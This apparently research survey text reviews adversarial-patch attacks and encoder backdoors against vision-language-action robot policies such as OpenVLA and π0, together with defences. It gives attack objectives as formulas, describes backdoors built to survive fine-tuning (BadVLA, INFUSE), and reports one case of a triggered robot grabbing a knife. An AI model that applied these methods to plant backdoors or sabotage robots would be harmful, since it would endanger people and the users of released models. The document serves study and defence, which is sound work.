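How much a public encoder's weights help an attacker should depend on how far the robot's developers retrained the encoder, as it did for the image classifiers that Pulfer and colleagues attacked. In the robot studies, researchers computed patches from the weights of a finished robot model, either the victim itself or another one, and did not test patches computed on the original SigLIP or DINOv2. Their results show what an attacker can do with the encoder of a released robot model such as OpenVLA, but they are only indirect evidence about attacks on a secret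 policy built on a public encoder.

### From the action output to the encoder's output

The earliest patch attacks on VLAs targeted the robot's movement. Taowen Wang and colleagues, who first posted *Exploring the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* in 2024, computed adversarial patches for OpenVLA. Their Untargeted Action Discrepancy Attack (UADA) searches for the patch $\delta$ that pushes the predicted movement furthest from the correct one, on average over many camera images:

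$$\max_{\delta}\;\mathbb{E}\,\big\|a-a^{\text{adv}}(\delta)\big\|_2^2$$

Here $a$ is the correct action and $a^{\text{adv}}$ is the policy's action with the patch in view. A second attack, UPA, does the same for only the three numbers that set the gripper's direction of travel.

To compute a UADA or UPA patch, the attacker needs the gradient of the action with respect to the pixels. Computing it means working back through the language model and the encoder, and Xu, Koh and colleagues (2025) point out in *Model-Agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models* that this requires all the model's weights. UADA also relies on the way OpenVLA codes movements as numbered tokens, and UPA on the type of robot arm. The paper's own method, the Embedding Disruption Patch Attack (EDPA), uses only the image tokens and the vectors of the words in the instruction.

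EDPA's objective has two terms. Let $z_i$ be the image token at position $i$ in the clean picture and $z'_i$ the token at the same position with the patch in view. The first term is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{tokens}}=-\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{e^{\cos(z_i,z'_i)/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{\cos(z_i,z'_j)/\tau}},$$

where $N$ is the number of tokens and $\tau$ a fixed scale. The fraction is the probability of finding the right partner for a clean token among all the tokens of the altered picture. CLIP's loss has the same form, but CLIP's developers minimised it to match images with captions, while the attacker maximises it to break the match between an image and its altered copy. If the clean token resembles all 256 of OpenVLA's altered tokens equally, the term reaches $\log 256$, or about 5.5.

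The second term measures how far the patch disturbs the match between the picture and the instruction. With $w_j$ for the vector of the $j$-th of $M$ words,

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{words}}=\frac{1}{NM}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\big|\cos(z_i,w_j)-\cos(z'_i,w_j)\big|.$$

EDPA maximises a weighted sum of two terms, neither of which includes an action. One term grows when the patch changes how well image tokens match a word. For example, if the tokens covering a bowl match the word "bowl" in the clean picture, the term grows if the patch weakens that match. It also grows if the patch makes the tokens covering a drawer start to match "bowl".

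Computing the second term requires more than a public encoder. It also requires the word vectors and the projector, which makes image tokens comparable with words. Both belong to the robot model, and a SigLIP download includes neither. Xu and colleagues also computed a separate patch for each victim model, using that model's own encoder. "Model-agnostic" in their title means that the same method can be applied to many models, but an attacker still needs part of each one.

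On LIBERO, EDPA made OpenVLA fail every attempt in all four task groups. UADA and UPA, which had access to the whole model, each produced an average failure rate of 97.4 percent. These rates are all too close to 100 percent to rank the three attacks, but an attack evidently doesn't need access to the language model to defeat OpenVLA.

EDPA did less damage to the two models with a wrist camera. OpenVLA-OFT failed 64.8 percent of attempts and π0 failed 46.1 percent. For these models, Xu and colleagues pasted a different patch into each camera's image because they could not calculate how one object would look from both a fixed camera and a moving wrist camera. The two results therefore don't show how well a physical sticker in a room would work.

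### Random patches as a control

Any patch hides part of the scene, even one with no computed pattern, so researchers run the same tasks with a patch of random noise to measure how much harm the computation adds. *VLAGuard* (Yin and Zhang, 2026) lists the results for three models. The table gives failure rates in percent, averaged over the four LIBERO groups. The last two columns are differences between the first three.

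| Robot model | No patch | Random patch | EDPA | Added by a random patch | Added by the computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 23.2 | 49.5 | 100.0 | 26.3 | 50.5 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 3.2 | 19.7 | 64.8 | 16.5 | 45.1 |
| π0 | 14.5 | 19.2 | 46.1 | 4.7 | 26.9 |

OpenVLA's failure rate rises by 76.8 points under the attack, but covering part of the view with meaningless noise (middle column) already causes about a third of that rise. Subtracting the noise effect only approximates the effect of the computed pattern, because OpenVLA fails every attempt under the attack and a stronger attack would have produced the same figure. For π0, most of the harm comes from the computed pattern and little from covering part of the view.

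Yin and Zhang probably copied their EDPA figures for OpenVLA-OFT and π0 from Xu and colleagues, since the figures match to the last digit, including the margins of error. If so, the random and computed patches in these two rows come from different experiments. Xu and colleagues also tested random patches, with average failure rates of 14.3 percent for OpenVLA-OFT and 19.4 percent for π0, and these results lead to the same conclusion.

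Random noise is an imperfect control for covering part of the view, because the encoder may also react to the unusual texture. A plain grey patch would separate the two effects. The effect of a random patch also varies between laboratories. In *VLA-Hijack* (Fu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a random patch of about the same size raised the average failure rate of four OpenVLA models only from 25.6 to 31.9 percent. Each attack therefore needs a control from the same experiment, with the patch in the same position.

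*One Patch, Many Policies* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that some computed patches do no more harm than random noise. One of the robot policies tested was FastWAM, a world action model, which is trained to predict how a scene will develop as well as what to do. On LIBERO's spatial tasks, FastWAM failed 2 percent of attempts without a patch and 45 percent with a random one. Six patches, each computed by a different method with full access to FastWAM, produced failure rates between 42 and 61 percent. Two of the six did slightly less harm than the random patch, although differences of a few points are not meaningful with 100 attempts per condition. Without the random patch as a control, all six could have been reported as successful attacks.

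The trials on physical robots report no control with a random patch, although a patch's surface, shadow and reflections could all matter there. Wang, Li and Xu (2026), in *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency*, used UPA against OpenVLA on a real arm that had to put a toy duck in a bowl. Successes fell from 19 to 5 out of 20. In Yin and Zhang's 500 attempts at five tasks, a robot under attack succeeded 23.0 percent of the time. Covering the view could explain part of the fall from 19 successes to 5, but is unlikely to explain all of such a large drop.

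Yin and Zhang's physical trials used their own attack, VASA. It disturbs the encoder's output much as EDPA does, but it also draws the action tokens' attention towards the patch, which requires access to the policy's later layers. In simulation, it raised the failure rate to 97.7 percent for OpenVLA-OFT and 62.6 percent for π0, well above the EDPA figures. This suggests that knowing the rest of the policy still helps an attacker when the victim is harder to defeat than OpenVLA. The paper describes the attacker as having full access to the victim but also presents these results as transfer between models, so it is unclear which model's weights were used to compute the patches.

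### Transfer to other robot models

An attacker who has none of the victim's weights, not even its encoder's, has to compute the patch on a different model. Lu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *When Robots Obey the Patch*, argue that a disturbance of the encoder's output should carry over, because encoders in different robot models represent images in similar ways. They assume that a linear map $A$ turns the source model's features into the victim's, up to an error $e$:

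$$f_{\text{victim}}(x)=f_{\text{source}}(x)\,A+e(x)$$

Let $\Delta z$ be the change that a patch causes in the source's features and $\Delta g$ the change in the victim's. Subtracting the equation for the clean image from the one for the altered image gives $\Delta g=\Delta z\,A+\Delta e$. If $A$ shrinks no vector by more than the factor $\sigma_{\min}$, and $\Delta e$ is never longer than $\varepsilon$, then

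$$\|\Delta g\|_2\;\ge\;\sigma_{\min}\,\|\Delta z\|_2-\varepsilon.$$

A large enough change in the source's features therefore forces a change in the victim's.

The inequality is correct, but its usefulness depends on $\sigma_{\min}$ and the size of the error. If $A$ shrinks even one direction almost to zero, $\sigma_{\min}$ is close to zero and the bound guarantees nothing. The error may also be large, since the best linear map explained only about 65 percent of the variance in the features. Even if the victim's tokens do shift, that may not cause a failure. The argument makes transfer plausible, but it has to be tested experimentally.

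UPA-RFAS, the attack of Lu and colleagues, moves the source model's image tokens away from their clean values. It does this with two terms, one much like EDPA's and one that measures the plain distance between the attacked and clean tokens. A third term draws the language model's attention to the patch, and a fourth pulls the patch's features towards words for actions and directions. While computing the patch, the method also counteracts it by adding faint noise to each training image, so that only a pattern that works despite the noise remains.

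UPA-RFAS patches computed on a version of OpenVLA raised the failure rate of one OpenVLA-OFT model, trained on all four LIBERO groups, from 1.8 to 94.3 percent. Attacks on the action output, computed on the same source model, produced failure rates of 31 to 59 percent. Four OpenVLA-OFT models that were each trained on one group failed less often, averaging 56.5 percent under UPA-RFAS and 22 to 39 percent under the action attacks. The comparison has no random patch, but Xu and colleagues measured a 14.3 percent failure rate for OpenVLA-OFT with one, which suggests that covering part of the view causes only a small share of the failures.

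Nearly all of UPA-RFAS's effect comes from disturbing the encoder's output. Lu and colleagues removed one part of the method at a time and recomputed the patch from photographs of real robots. The full method made the four specialised models fail 38.5 percent of simulated attempts. Without the terms that move the image tokens, the failure rate was 14.3 percent, about the same as with a random patch. Removing the attention term, the word term or the added noise lowered the full method's rate by at most two points. Each figure is an average over 400 attempts, so differences that small could be due to chance.

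All these victim models descend from OpenVLA, so the test is easier than the phrase "unknown architectures" in the paper's abstract suggests. In the trials by Wang and colleagues, UPA-RFAS had little effect on π0 even when they computed the patch on π0 itself, using images from LIBERO's spatial tasks. Averaged over the four task groups, the failure rate rose from 8 to 24 percent. EDPA raised it to 19 percent, and nearly all the increase came from the spatial and long tasks. On the object and goal tasks, π0 did as well with the EDPA patch as without it. A patch can evidently fail to transfer to new tasks even on the same model.

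VLA-Hijack, the attack by Fu and colleagues, was tested on a wider range of victims. It tries to make the policy mistake the patch for the robot's own arm. One part of its objective lowers the similarity between clean and altered image tokens,

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{suppress}}=\frac{\sum_i W_i\cos(z'_i,z_i)}{\sum_i W_i},$$

with larger weights $W_i$ where the encoder's attention is strongest, which Fu and colleagues take to be mainly the arm. The other part pulls the tokens under the patch towards words such as "robot" and "arm", and alternately towards the average feature of the real arm in clean pictures.

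They computed the patch on an OpenVLA model trained for LIBERO's spatial tasks and tried it on that model and 11 others. The source model failed every attempt. The other 11 failed 61.6 percent of attempts on average, but the rate varied widely between model families. The table gives mean failure rates in percent, calculated from the paper's results for each model. The UADA column shows the version that transferred best.

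| Victims | Vision encoder | No patch | Random patch | UADA | VLA-Hijack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three other OpenVLA models | SigLIP and DINOv2, fine-tuned with OpenVLA | 28.7 | 33.5 | 96.2 | 99.9 |
| Four UniVLA models | SigLIP and DINOv2 | 5.1 | 6.9 | 18.4 | 73.6 |
| Four CronusVLA models | not stated | 8.3 | 9.6 | 12.7 | 21.1 |

Almost any strong attack transfers between closely related models. UADA does nearly as well as VLA-Hijack on the other OpenVLA models, so targeting the encoder's output has no clear advantage there. It does help on UniVLA, which uses the same pair of encoders but produces movements differently. Compared with a random patch, UADA raised UniVLA's failure rate by about 11 points and VLA-Hijack raised it by 67.

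This pattern fits the idea that a shared encoder helps a patch transfer, but does not prove it. Fu and colleagues do not say which encoder CronusVLA uses, and CronusVLA also differs by processing several frames at once, which could weaken the effect of a disturbed image. A shared encoder also does not guarantee transfer. The four UniVLA models have the same encoder design, yet their failure rates under the patch range from 25.2 percent on the goal tasks to 100 percent on the object tasks.

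The results with UniVLA as the source support the same conclusion. Patches computed on each of the four UniVLA models made the OpenVLA models fail 87 percent of attempts on average, the other UniVLA models 76 percent, and CronusVLA 17 percent. The OpenVLA models failed more often than the other UniVLA models partly because they fail more often without any patch, so a victim's weakness can matter more than its relationship to the source. In one case, the patch computed on the UniVLA model for object tasks made the goal-task model fail 78.0 percent of attempts, compared with 63.8 percent for the patch computed on the goal-task model itself.

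Fu and colleagues also ran a test closer to the situation of an attacker who has only a public release. They computed patches on the original OpenVLA from photographs of real robots, then used them against the models fine-tuned for the simulator. VLA-Hijack made the four fine-tuned OpenVLA models fail 99.8 percent of attempts, so fine-tuning on new tasks did not protect them. Its average failure rate across all 12 victim models was 63.7 percent. The action attacks lost almost all their effect when the images changed from real to simulated, with average failure rates of 18 to 21 percent, against 16 percent for random noise.

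### Attacks on the action-generating layers

These comparisons suggest that attacks on a model's actions transfer badly because they exploit details of one action head, but later results with DRIFT (Tae and Lee, 2026) contradict this as a general claim. Fu and colleagues make the argument about UADA and related attacks, which depend on OpenVLA's numbered action tokens. π0 and π0.5 have no such tokens, since they generate movements by removing noise. DRIFT targets this process.

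Liu and colleagues adapted DRIFT and UPA-RFAS to FastWAM, computed both patches on it, and tested them on four other policies. Their own attack, OAPA, targets the last internal vectors of the action-generating part, just before the movement is read out, and pushes them away from their clean values. One version measures this change by distance and the other by angle. LaWAM and Cosmos Policy are also world action models. The table gives failure rates in percent, averaged over the four LIBERO groups, and uses the angle version of OAPA.

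| Robot policy | No patch | Random patch | UPA-RFAS | DRIFT | OAPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FastWAM, the source | 4.50 | 37.75 | 51.25 | 59.25 | 67.50 |
| LaWAM | 1.00 | 7.75 | 19.00 | 44.00 | 63.25 |
| Cosmos Policy | 1.50 | 14.00 | 25.50 | 55.00 | 61.25 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 3.75 | 12.50 | 33.75 | 44.75 | 50.00 |
| π0 | 7.00 | 23.75 | 51.00 | 65.25 | 74.00 |

DRIFT and OAPA did more harm than UPA-RFAS on every policy. An attack aimed at the action side can therefore transfer across quite different designs, and UADA probably transfers poorly because it depends on one way of coding movements. Two of UPA-RFAS's designers also worked on OAPA, so the older UPA-RFAS is less likely than usual to have been adapted unfairly, but it was developed for OpenVLA and may suit FastWAM less well.

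The success of UPA-RFAS seems to depend on the relationship between source and victim. The attack made the four specialised OpenVLA-OFT models fail 56.5 percent of attempts when computed on OpenVLA from simulated images, but made OpenVLA-OFT fail 33.75 percent when computed on FastWAM, also from simulated images. The two studies used different patch positions and adapted the method differently, so part of the gap may be unrelated to the encoder. Liu and colleagues do not name the encoders of their five policies, so readers cannot use their table to compare victims that share an encoder with FastWAM with those that do not.

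Even attacks that target the action usually act through the encoder, because a patch can only change the image. They use the rest of the policy to find which token changes affect the action. In the earlier approximation $\Delta a\approx J\,\Delta z$, EDPA looks for a large $\Delta z$ without knowing $J$, while DRIFT and OAPA can avoid token changes that $J$ would cancel. If the policy is secret, the attacker lacks this information but may be able to get a usable substitute from a similar policy.

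### Do the patches imitate the robot's arm?

Several research groups noticed that computed patches look like parts of a robot arm, even when the objective didn't involve arms. Xu and colleagues saw this in patches from EDPA, UADA and UPA. They suspect that VLA encoders overfit to robot arms during training, because the datasets are small and an arm fills much of nearly every picture from a fixed camera. π0's training included wrist-camera pictures from the start, which would explain why its patches look less like an arm and why EDPA harms it less. However, π0 differs from OpenVLA in many other ways, so its lower failure rate is only weak support for this explanation.

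Fu and colleagues propose a more specific mechanism, in which a patch that looks like the robot's arm makes the policy plan from the wrong starting point, because the policy has to locate its own arm in the picture before it can plan a movement towards an object. They tested this by using a plain picture of an arm as the patch instead of computing one. The OpenVLA model for spatial tasks failed 66.2 percent of attempts with this picture, compared with 26.8 percent with random noise. The average failure rate rose only from 6.9 to 10.3 percent for UniVLA and from 9.6 to 10.0 percent for CronusVLA.

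VLA-Hijack gives mixed evidence that its patch works by replacing the real arm with a false one. When Fu and colleagues removed the term that suppresses the original tokens, the attack had almost no effect on UniVLA, even though the patch still imitated an arm. They conclude that the real arm must disappear from the features before a false one can replace it. But the suppression term applies to every token, with more weight on some, so it also resembles EDPA's general disturbance of the image. The ablation would support the arm explanation better if a version with equal weights on all tokens had failed.

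Wang and colleagues measured the resemblance in the encoder's features instead of judging it by eye. They fitted one normal distribution to the tokens that cover the arm in clean images and another to the background tokens. With $D_R$ and $D_B$ for the squared distance of a token $z$ from each distribution, scaled by its spread, they score the token's likeness to a robot as

$$r(z)=D_B(z)-D_R(z).$$

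Under UADA, high scores appeared at the patch, as if a second robot had entered the scene. UPA-RFAS reportedly had a similar effect. Lu and colleagues say their patch avoids imitating objects, which may be true of how it looks to a person but not of its features. VLA-Hijack mainly lowered the scores at the real arm and changed tokens throughout the image.

Wang and colleagues then added a picture of a complete second arm to the scene. OpenVLA's average failure rate rose from 32 to 96 percent, and π0's from 8 to 55 percent. The added arm looks natural and was not produced by an optimiser. It is also large, so the policies may have reacted partly to the clutter. Wang and colleagues do not report a comparison with another object of the same size, such as a lamp.

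The most direct experiment forced an attack to leave the robot's features alone. Wang and colleagues recomputed UADA with a penalty on changes to the tokens that cover the real arm, roughly

$$\max_{\delta}\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\big\|a-a^{\text{adv}}\big\|_2^2-\lambda\,d_{\text{arm}}(\delta)\Big],$$

where $d_{\text{arm}}$ is the normalised squared distance between the arm's clean and altered tokens. With a small $\lambda$, the attack remained effective. As $\lambda$ grew, its success rate fell to about the level of a random patch. They conclude that disturbing the robot's features contributes substantially to the attack. The experiment covered only OpenVLA on the spatial tasks.

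Penalising changes to any large group of tokens might have had the same effect, because self-attention spreads a patch's influence across the image and a strong penalty leaves the optimiser little freedom. Repeating the experiment with the target object's tokens would show whether the arm's tokens matter more. The result is also hard to reconcile with the maps in the same paper, where UADA changes mainly the tokens at the patch, so preserving the arm's tokens should have weakened the attack very little. Either small changes to those tokens matter a great deal, or the penalty weakened the attack for a more general reason.

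DRIFT and OAPA show that an attack can do well without an explicit term for the arm. This alone does not refute the arm explanation, since UADA has no such term either and still produced arm-like patches. Another result from Liu and colleagues is harder to reconcile with that explanation. In six long tasks involving two objects, they moved the patch from the first object to the second without changing it. With the distance version of OAPA, the five policies failed 290 of 300 attempts, but in 253 of these failures the robot still completed its work on the first object. A robot that had lost track of its arm should have failed on the first object too, unless the patch took effect only when the arm came near it.

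The same patches also did far less harm when placed on the table away from the task's objects. FastWAM failed at most 26.75 percent of attempts with a computed patch there, compared with 37.75 percent with random noise close to an object. For these policies, the damage seems to depend heavily on how the patch disturbs the view of the object the robot is about to handle. Liu and colleagues did not measure how much their patches resemble an arm in the encoder's features, so both effects could be present. The evidence for the arm explanation is strongest for OpenVLA, the model on which researchers have tested it most.

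## Hidden triggers planted in the encoder

An attacker who plants a backdoor creates a new weakness in a model, often before the robot's developers have started work, whereas an adversarial patch exploits a weakness the model already has. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng et al., 2026) describes encoders such as CLIP and SigLIP as shared backbones whose vulnerabilities spread to every system built on them. A backdoor in a downloaded encoder or VLA may therefore pass into every policy fine-tuned from it, even if the fine-tuning demonstrations are clean.

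The consequences can be worse than a failed task. *TMT* (2026), a paper on detecting backdoors while a robot is running, includes a demonstration in which a robot that is supposed to put a carrot in a pot picks up a knife instead when the trigger is in view.

### Backdoors in pretrained encoders

*BadEncoder* (Jia, Liu and Gong, 2021) introduced the idea of planting a backdoor in a pretrained encoder instead of a finished classifier. The attacker may be the encoder's publisher, or a third party who alters a clean encoder and republishes it. Neither has access to the data or training process of the models that others build on the encoder.

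Let $f$ be the clean encoder and $f'$ the altered one. For an ordinary image $x$ and the same image with the trigger, $\tilde x$, the attacker wants

$$f'(x)\approx f(x),\qquad f'(\tilde x)\approx f'(r),$$

where $r$ is a picture from a class that the attacker has chosen, such as a stop sign. The first condition keeps everything built on the encoder working normally. Because of the second, a classifier that recognises $r$ will give the same label to any image that contains the trigger. The developer completes the attack unknowingly by training this classifier on clean data.

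In six combinations of encoder and task, the classifiers gave the attacker's label to 95.0 to 99.7 percent of triggered images. Accuracy on clean images usually stayed within one percentage point of normal. The attack still worked when the attacker had only unrelated images to train with, but its success depended on the reference picture $r$. With two others, success fell to 11.6 and 0.2 percent, because the attack fails if the finished classifier does not recognise the picture.

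Jia and colleagues used the encoder as a fixed source of features, so their results do not show whether the backdoor would survive retraining. A robot policy also has no list of labels from which the attacker could choose a target.

### Separating triggered images from clean ones

*BadVLA* (2025) adapts the idea to robots and needs no target class. The attacker is a company that trains the model for a customer. It first trains the perception module so that clean images keep roughly their old features, while images containing the trigger produce very different ones. It then freezes this module and trains the rest of the policy on clean demonstrations.

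In the notation $a=g_\phi(f_\theta(x),\ell,s)$, the backdoor is in the encoder $f_\theta$, and the policy $g_\phi$ is trained only on clean data. The policy learns to act on the features of ordinary images, so it still performs well when the trigger is absent. When the trigger appears, $g_\phi$ receives tokens unlike any in its training, and the arm gradually drifts off course without the attacker having to specify a wrong movement.

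The paper tests three triggers on OpenVLA models for the four LIBERO task groups. Without a trigger, the backdoored models succeeded in 93.3 to 100 percent of attempts, at most five points below the unaltered models. With a trigger, they failed every attempt in ten of the 12 combinations and succeeded in 5 percent in the other two. The paper combines both requirements in one measure of attack success,

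$$A=\min\left(1,\;\left(1-\frac{S'_{\text{trigger}}}{S_{\text{trigger}}}\right)\frac{S'_{\text{clean}}}{S_{\text{clean}}}\right),$$

where $S'$ is the backdoored model's success rate and $S$ the unaltered model's under the same conditions. A model that always fails scores zero, because it would fool nobody. BadVLA averaged between 96.1 and 98.3 percent, depending on the trigger.

Keeping clean features close to their original values is not enough to preserve clean performance. Without the second stage, the robot failed every task even when no trigger was present. The rest of the policy evidently has to adapt to the altered perception module.

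In *AttackVLA*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) repeated the attack on OpenVLA, π0-FAST and SpatialVLA, which also uses 3D position information. With the trigger present, all three policies failed 98 to 100 percent of the time on average. They also tried to make the robot carry out a whole sequence of movements chosen by the attacker, using poisoned demonstrations with a trigger in both the image and the instruction. This worked in an average of 58.4 percent of simulated attempts, so making a robot fail is considerably easier than controlling it.

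The backdoor can lower a policy's performance even when the trigger is absent. In *TrustVLA*, Fu, Guo and colleagues (2026) planted BadVLA in π0.5 and ran the backdoored policy on a real arm. With the trigger, the robot succeeded in 1 of 30 attempts on each of two tasks. Without it, the robot succeeded in 28 of 30 attempts on one task, compared with 30 for the clean policy, and in 17 of 30 on the other, compared with 26. A developer might notice a drop like the second one, but only by comparing the model with a clean version of it.

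The "perception module" that BadVLA changes in its first stage differs between models. In OpenVLA, only the projector was changed, so checking the encoder's weights would have revealed nothing wrong. In SpatialVLA, both the encoder and the projector were changed. On each of three tasks, the backdoored SpatialVLA failed every attempt with the trigger but succeeded in 70 percent of attempts without it, compared with 70 or 80 percent for the original model.

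### What survives fine-tuning

Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Inject Once Survive Later*, consider an attacker who tampers with a VLA before its release and has no influence on what users do with it afterwards. Their attack, INFUSE, exploits the fact that fine-tuning changes some parts of a model much less than others. To find the stable parts, they fine-tuned clean models on several sets of tasks and compared the weights before and after. For a module $i$ with $N_i$ weights, the simplest of their three measures is the average change

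$$D_i=\frac{1}{N_i}\sum_{p=1}^{N_i}\big|\theta^{\text{after}}_{i,p}-\theta^{\text{before}}_{i,p}\big|.$$

The other two measures give more weight to changes that affect the loss and compare the module's outputs.

The vision encoder, the projector and the language model changed 100 to 1,000 times less than the action head and the small network that processes joint readings. INFUSE plants its backdoor in these three stable modules, which make up most of the model, and leaves the others unchanged.

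The next table shows attack success in percent after users fine-tune the model on clean data, using the same measure as before. BadNet is an older method that pairs a trigger with a wrong label in the training data. Adversarial-VLA adapts UADA, an earlier action attack, to train a backdoor.

| Backdoor | OpenVLA, LIBERO | π0.5, LIBERO | SpatialVLA, SimplerEnv | Real arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNet | 7.8 | not tested | not tested | not tested |
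| Adversarial-VLA | 27.4 | not tested | not tested | not tested |
| BadVLA | 31.7 | 45.2 | 39.4 | 36.6 |
| INFUSE | 95.3 | 85.9 | 91.7 | 79.8 |

On LIBERO, OpenVLA models backdoored with INFUSE succeeded in 92.2 to 98.0 percent of attempts without the trigger and at most 5.4 percent with it. On the real arm, the trigger reduced the backdoored robot's success rate from 28.3 to about 5 percent. This result is harder to interpret because even the unaltered robot succeeded in only 29.3 percent of attempts.

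*BadVLA* reports average attack success of 91 to 98 percent after retraining the backdoored models for other LIBERO groups, whereas Zhou and colleagues measured 31.7 percent. The two teams may have retrained different parts of the model. If the retraining in the original paper kept the perception module frozen, as the attack's second stage does, it could not have removed the backdoor. The backdoor still did harm in the tests by Zhou and colleagues, where the trigger reduced success on the spatial tasks from 92.4 to 54.0 percent.

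How well a backdoor survives fine-tuning depends heavily on where it is planted. Attack success after fine-tuning averaged 95.3 percent when the backdoor was in the stable modules, 42.2 percent when it was in the whole model, and 10.8 percent when it was in the modules that change most. The whole-model attack probably did worse than the stable-module attack, even though it also altered the stable modules, because the backdoor came to depend partly on the action head, which users then overwrote. Zhou and colleagues did not plant a backdoor in the encoder alone, so their results cannot show whether the encoder, the projector or the language model preserves it.

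### Rebuilding the suspicious part of the image

Li, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *When Attention Betrays*, propose a defence called Bera, which tries to remove the trigger from the picture before the policy acts on it. Bera needs no retraining of the robot policy, but it does need access to the image tokens and the attention maps. It first learns what normal tokens look like from successful clean episodes. With $\mu$ for their mean and $\Sigma$ for their covariance, it flags a token $z$ if

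$$(z-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu)>\tau.$$

This distance takes into account that tokens normally vary more in some directions than in others. Bera then keeps only the flagged tokens that also receive unusually strong attention in the encoder's deeper layers. It hides the corresponding parts of the image, and a separate decoder fills them in from the surroundings before the image goes to the policy.

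The researchers tested Bera on real robots with OpenVLA and DexGraspVLA, a policy for robot hands. Here attack success is the share of triggered attempts in which the robot performs the attacker's unsafe action. The table shows percentages averaged over four tasks, calculated from the paper's results for 30 trials of each.

| Robot model | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, Bera | Clean success, no defence | Clean success, Bera |
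|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 93.3 | 5.0 | 82.5 | 80.0 |
| DexGraspVLA | 93.3 | 8.3 | 87.5 | 85.8 |

DeDe, the best earlier defence in the comparison, hides random parts of the image, but attacks on OpenVLA still succeeded 49.2 percent of the time. Even when a defence prevents the unsafe action, the robot may still fail at its task. With Bera, DexGraspVLA performed the correct action in 74.2 percent of triggered attempts.

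Bera was tested only on backdoors from poisoned demonstrations, not on BadVLA or INFUSE. Its first step might easily detect an encoder altered as in BadVLA, because the triggered features lie far from the clean ones. But if the trigger changes tokens across the whole image, Bera cannot identify which part to rebuild. It also performed less well on a trigger that looked natural in the scene. An attacker who knows about the defence could train the backdoor to keep its tokens within the normal range.

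TrustVLA fills part of this gap. It looks for unusual patterns of uncertainty in the language model's layers and tests whether hiding a small part of the image restores normal values. If so, it fills in that part. On OpenVLA, it reduced the average loss of success caused by the trigger from 100 percent to 7.0 percent for BadVLA and 2.2 percent for INFUSE. It raised no false alarms in 2,000 clean episodes for either attack. On the real arm with BadVLA, success with the trigger present rose from one in 30 to 15 in 30 on one task and 24 in 30 on the other. Three researchers worked on both Bera and TrustVLA, so the two sets of results are not fully independent.

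Simpler defences did little in the same tests. The robot still failed every triggered attempt with JPEG compression and added noise. Resetting suspicious weights to remove INFUSE gave inconsistent results. Zhou and colleagues found that attack success stayed at 90.4 percent, while Fu and colleagues measured an average loss of 60.1 percent, ranging from 21 to 99 percent across the task groups.

Bera and TrustVLA assume the trigger is in a limited part of the camera image. *When Backdoors Can Be Switched Off* (2026) instead studies backdoors that respond to the robot's joint readings. Repairing the image would not remove such a trigger.

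### Frozen and retrained encoders as carriers

If the encoder already contains a backdoor, freezing it is riskier than training it, because the developer's training cannot change the weights that hold the backdoor. The SpatialVLA experiment in *BadVLA* comes closest to testing this. The attacker froze the altered encoder and projector and trained the language model on clean data, much as an honest developer might. The robot still failed every triggered attempt. A developer who trained a new projector might get a different result.

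Retraining is not a reliable remedy either. It weakened BadVLA but hardly affected INFUSE. In experiments by Pulfer and colleagues, full retraining protected image classifiers from noise computed on the original encoder, but that noise, unlike INFUSE, was not designed to survive retraining.

Freezing also helps security because a frozen encoder stays identical to the published file, so a developer or customer can compare the two and rule out tampering by anyone in between. This check can't detect a backdoor that the publisher planted or one in the projector. Freezing also prevents poisoned demonstrations from changing the encoder, although they can still change the rest of the policy. None of these studies compares policies that freeze a backdoored encoder with policies that retrain the same one.

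These studies also do not establish whether contrastive or self-supervised encoders are more likely to carry a backdoor. Jia and colleagues successfully attacked both CLIP and an encoder that Google had trained on ImageNet without labels, but the two encoders differ in much more than their training objective. The AttackVLA comparison used complete robot models, and BadVLA succeeded almost every time on all of them, so the comparison could not reveal a difference between encoders.

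There is no strong reason to expect either family to be safer. An attacker only needs to control the encoder's outputs, and further training can change those whether or not the encoder first learned from captions. A backdoor could still survive better in one family if robot training changes that kind of encoder less. It is also unknown whether tampering with one half of a fused encoder would be enough. Work by Bhagwatkar and colleagues suggests that it might be, since they severely damaged a fused model's captions by attacking the DINOv2 input while the other encoder received a clean image.

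## Trials of defences at the encoder

Developers can defend a robot policy against misleading images by retraining the encoder, changing the projector that follows it, repairing the image before the encoder processes it, or checking the encoder's output against the robot's joint readings. Trials of these defences mostly cover adversarial patches and camera faults, because backdoors require separate methods.

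Besides the success rate under attack, a developer needs to know whether the defence makes the robot worse at ordinary tasks and whether it still works against attackers who know about it. Researchers check the second with an adaptive attack, which they compute against the defended model instead of the original.

### Retraining the encoder on attacked images

The usual approach is to train a copy of the encoder so that its output for an attacked image stays close to the frozen original's output for the clean image. If this works, the rest of the model receives nearly the same tokens as before and needs no retraining.

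FARE, a method for image encoders, does this with faint noise. Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, write its loss for an image $x$ as

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{FARE}}=\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\big\|f_0(x)-f(x+\delta)\big\|_2^2,$$

where $f_0$ is the original encoder and $f$ the one in training. In each step, an inner search finds the noise $\delta$ that moves the output furthest, and training then changes the weights of $f$ to reduce that movement. The loss also protects clean images, because $\delta=0$ is among the permitted changes and the maximum can never be smaller than the error on the clean image.

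FARE needs no labels or captions. An earlier method, TeCoA, compares images with class names, so it needs a text encoder, which CLIP has but DINOv2 does not. Croce and colleagues used FARE to train robust versions of CLIP, DINO and DINOv2 on ImageNet photographs, allowing changes of up to 4 levels out of 255 in each colour value.

The researchers tested the encoders on a similarity task. Given a reference image, the encoder has to pick which of two other images people judged more similar to it, so random guessing is right half the time. The researchers computed the attack separately for each encoder, with full access to its weights, so the robust versions faced an adaptive attacker. The table gives accuracy in percent for encoders of about the same size.

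| Encoder | Original, clean | Original, attacked | After FARE, clean | After FARE, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 85.1 | 0.0 | 90.6 | 71.5 |
| DINO | 90.2 | 1.1 | 90.9 | 72.2 |
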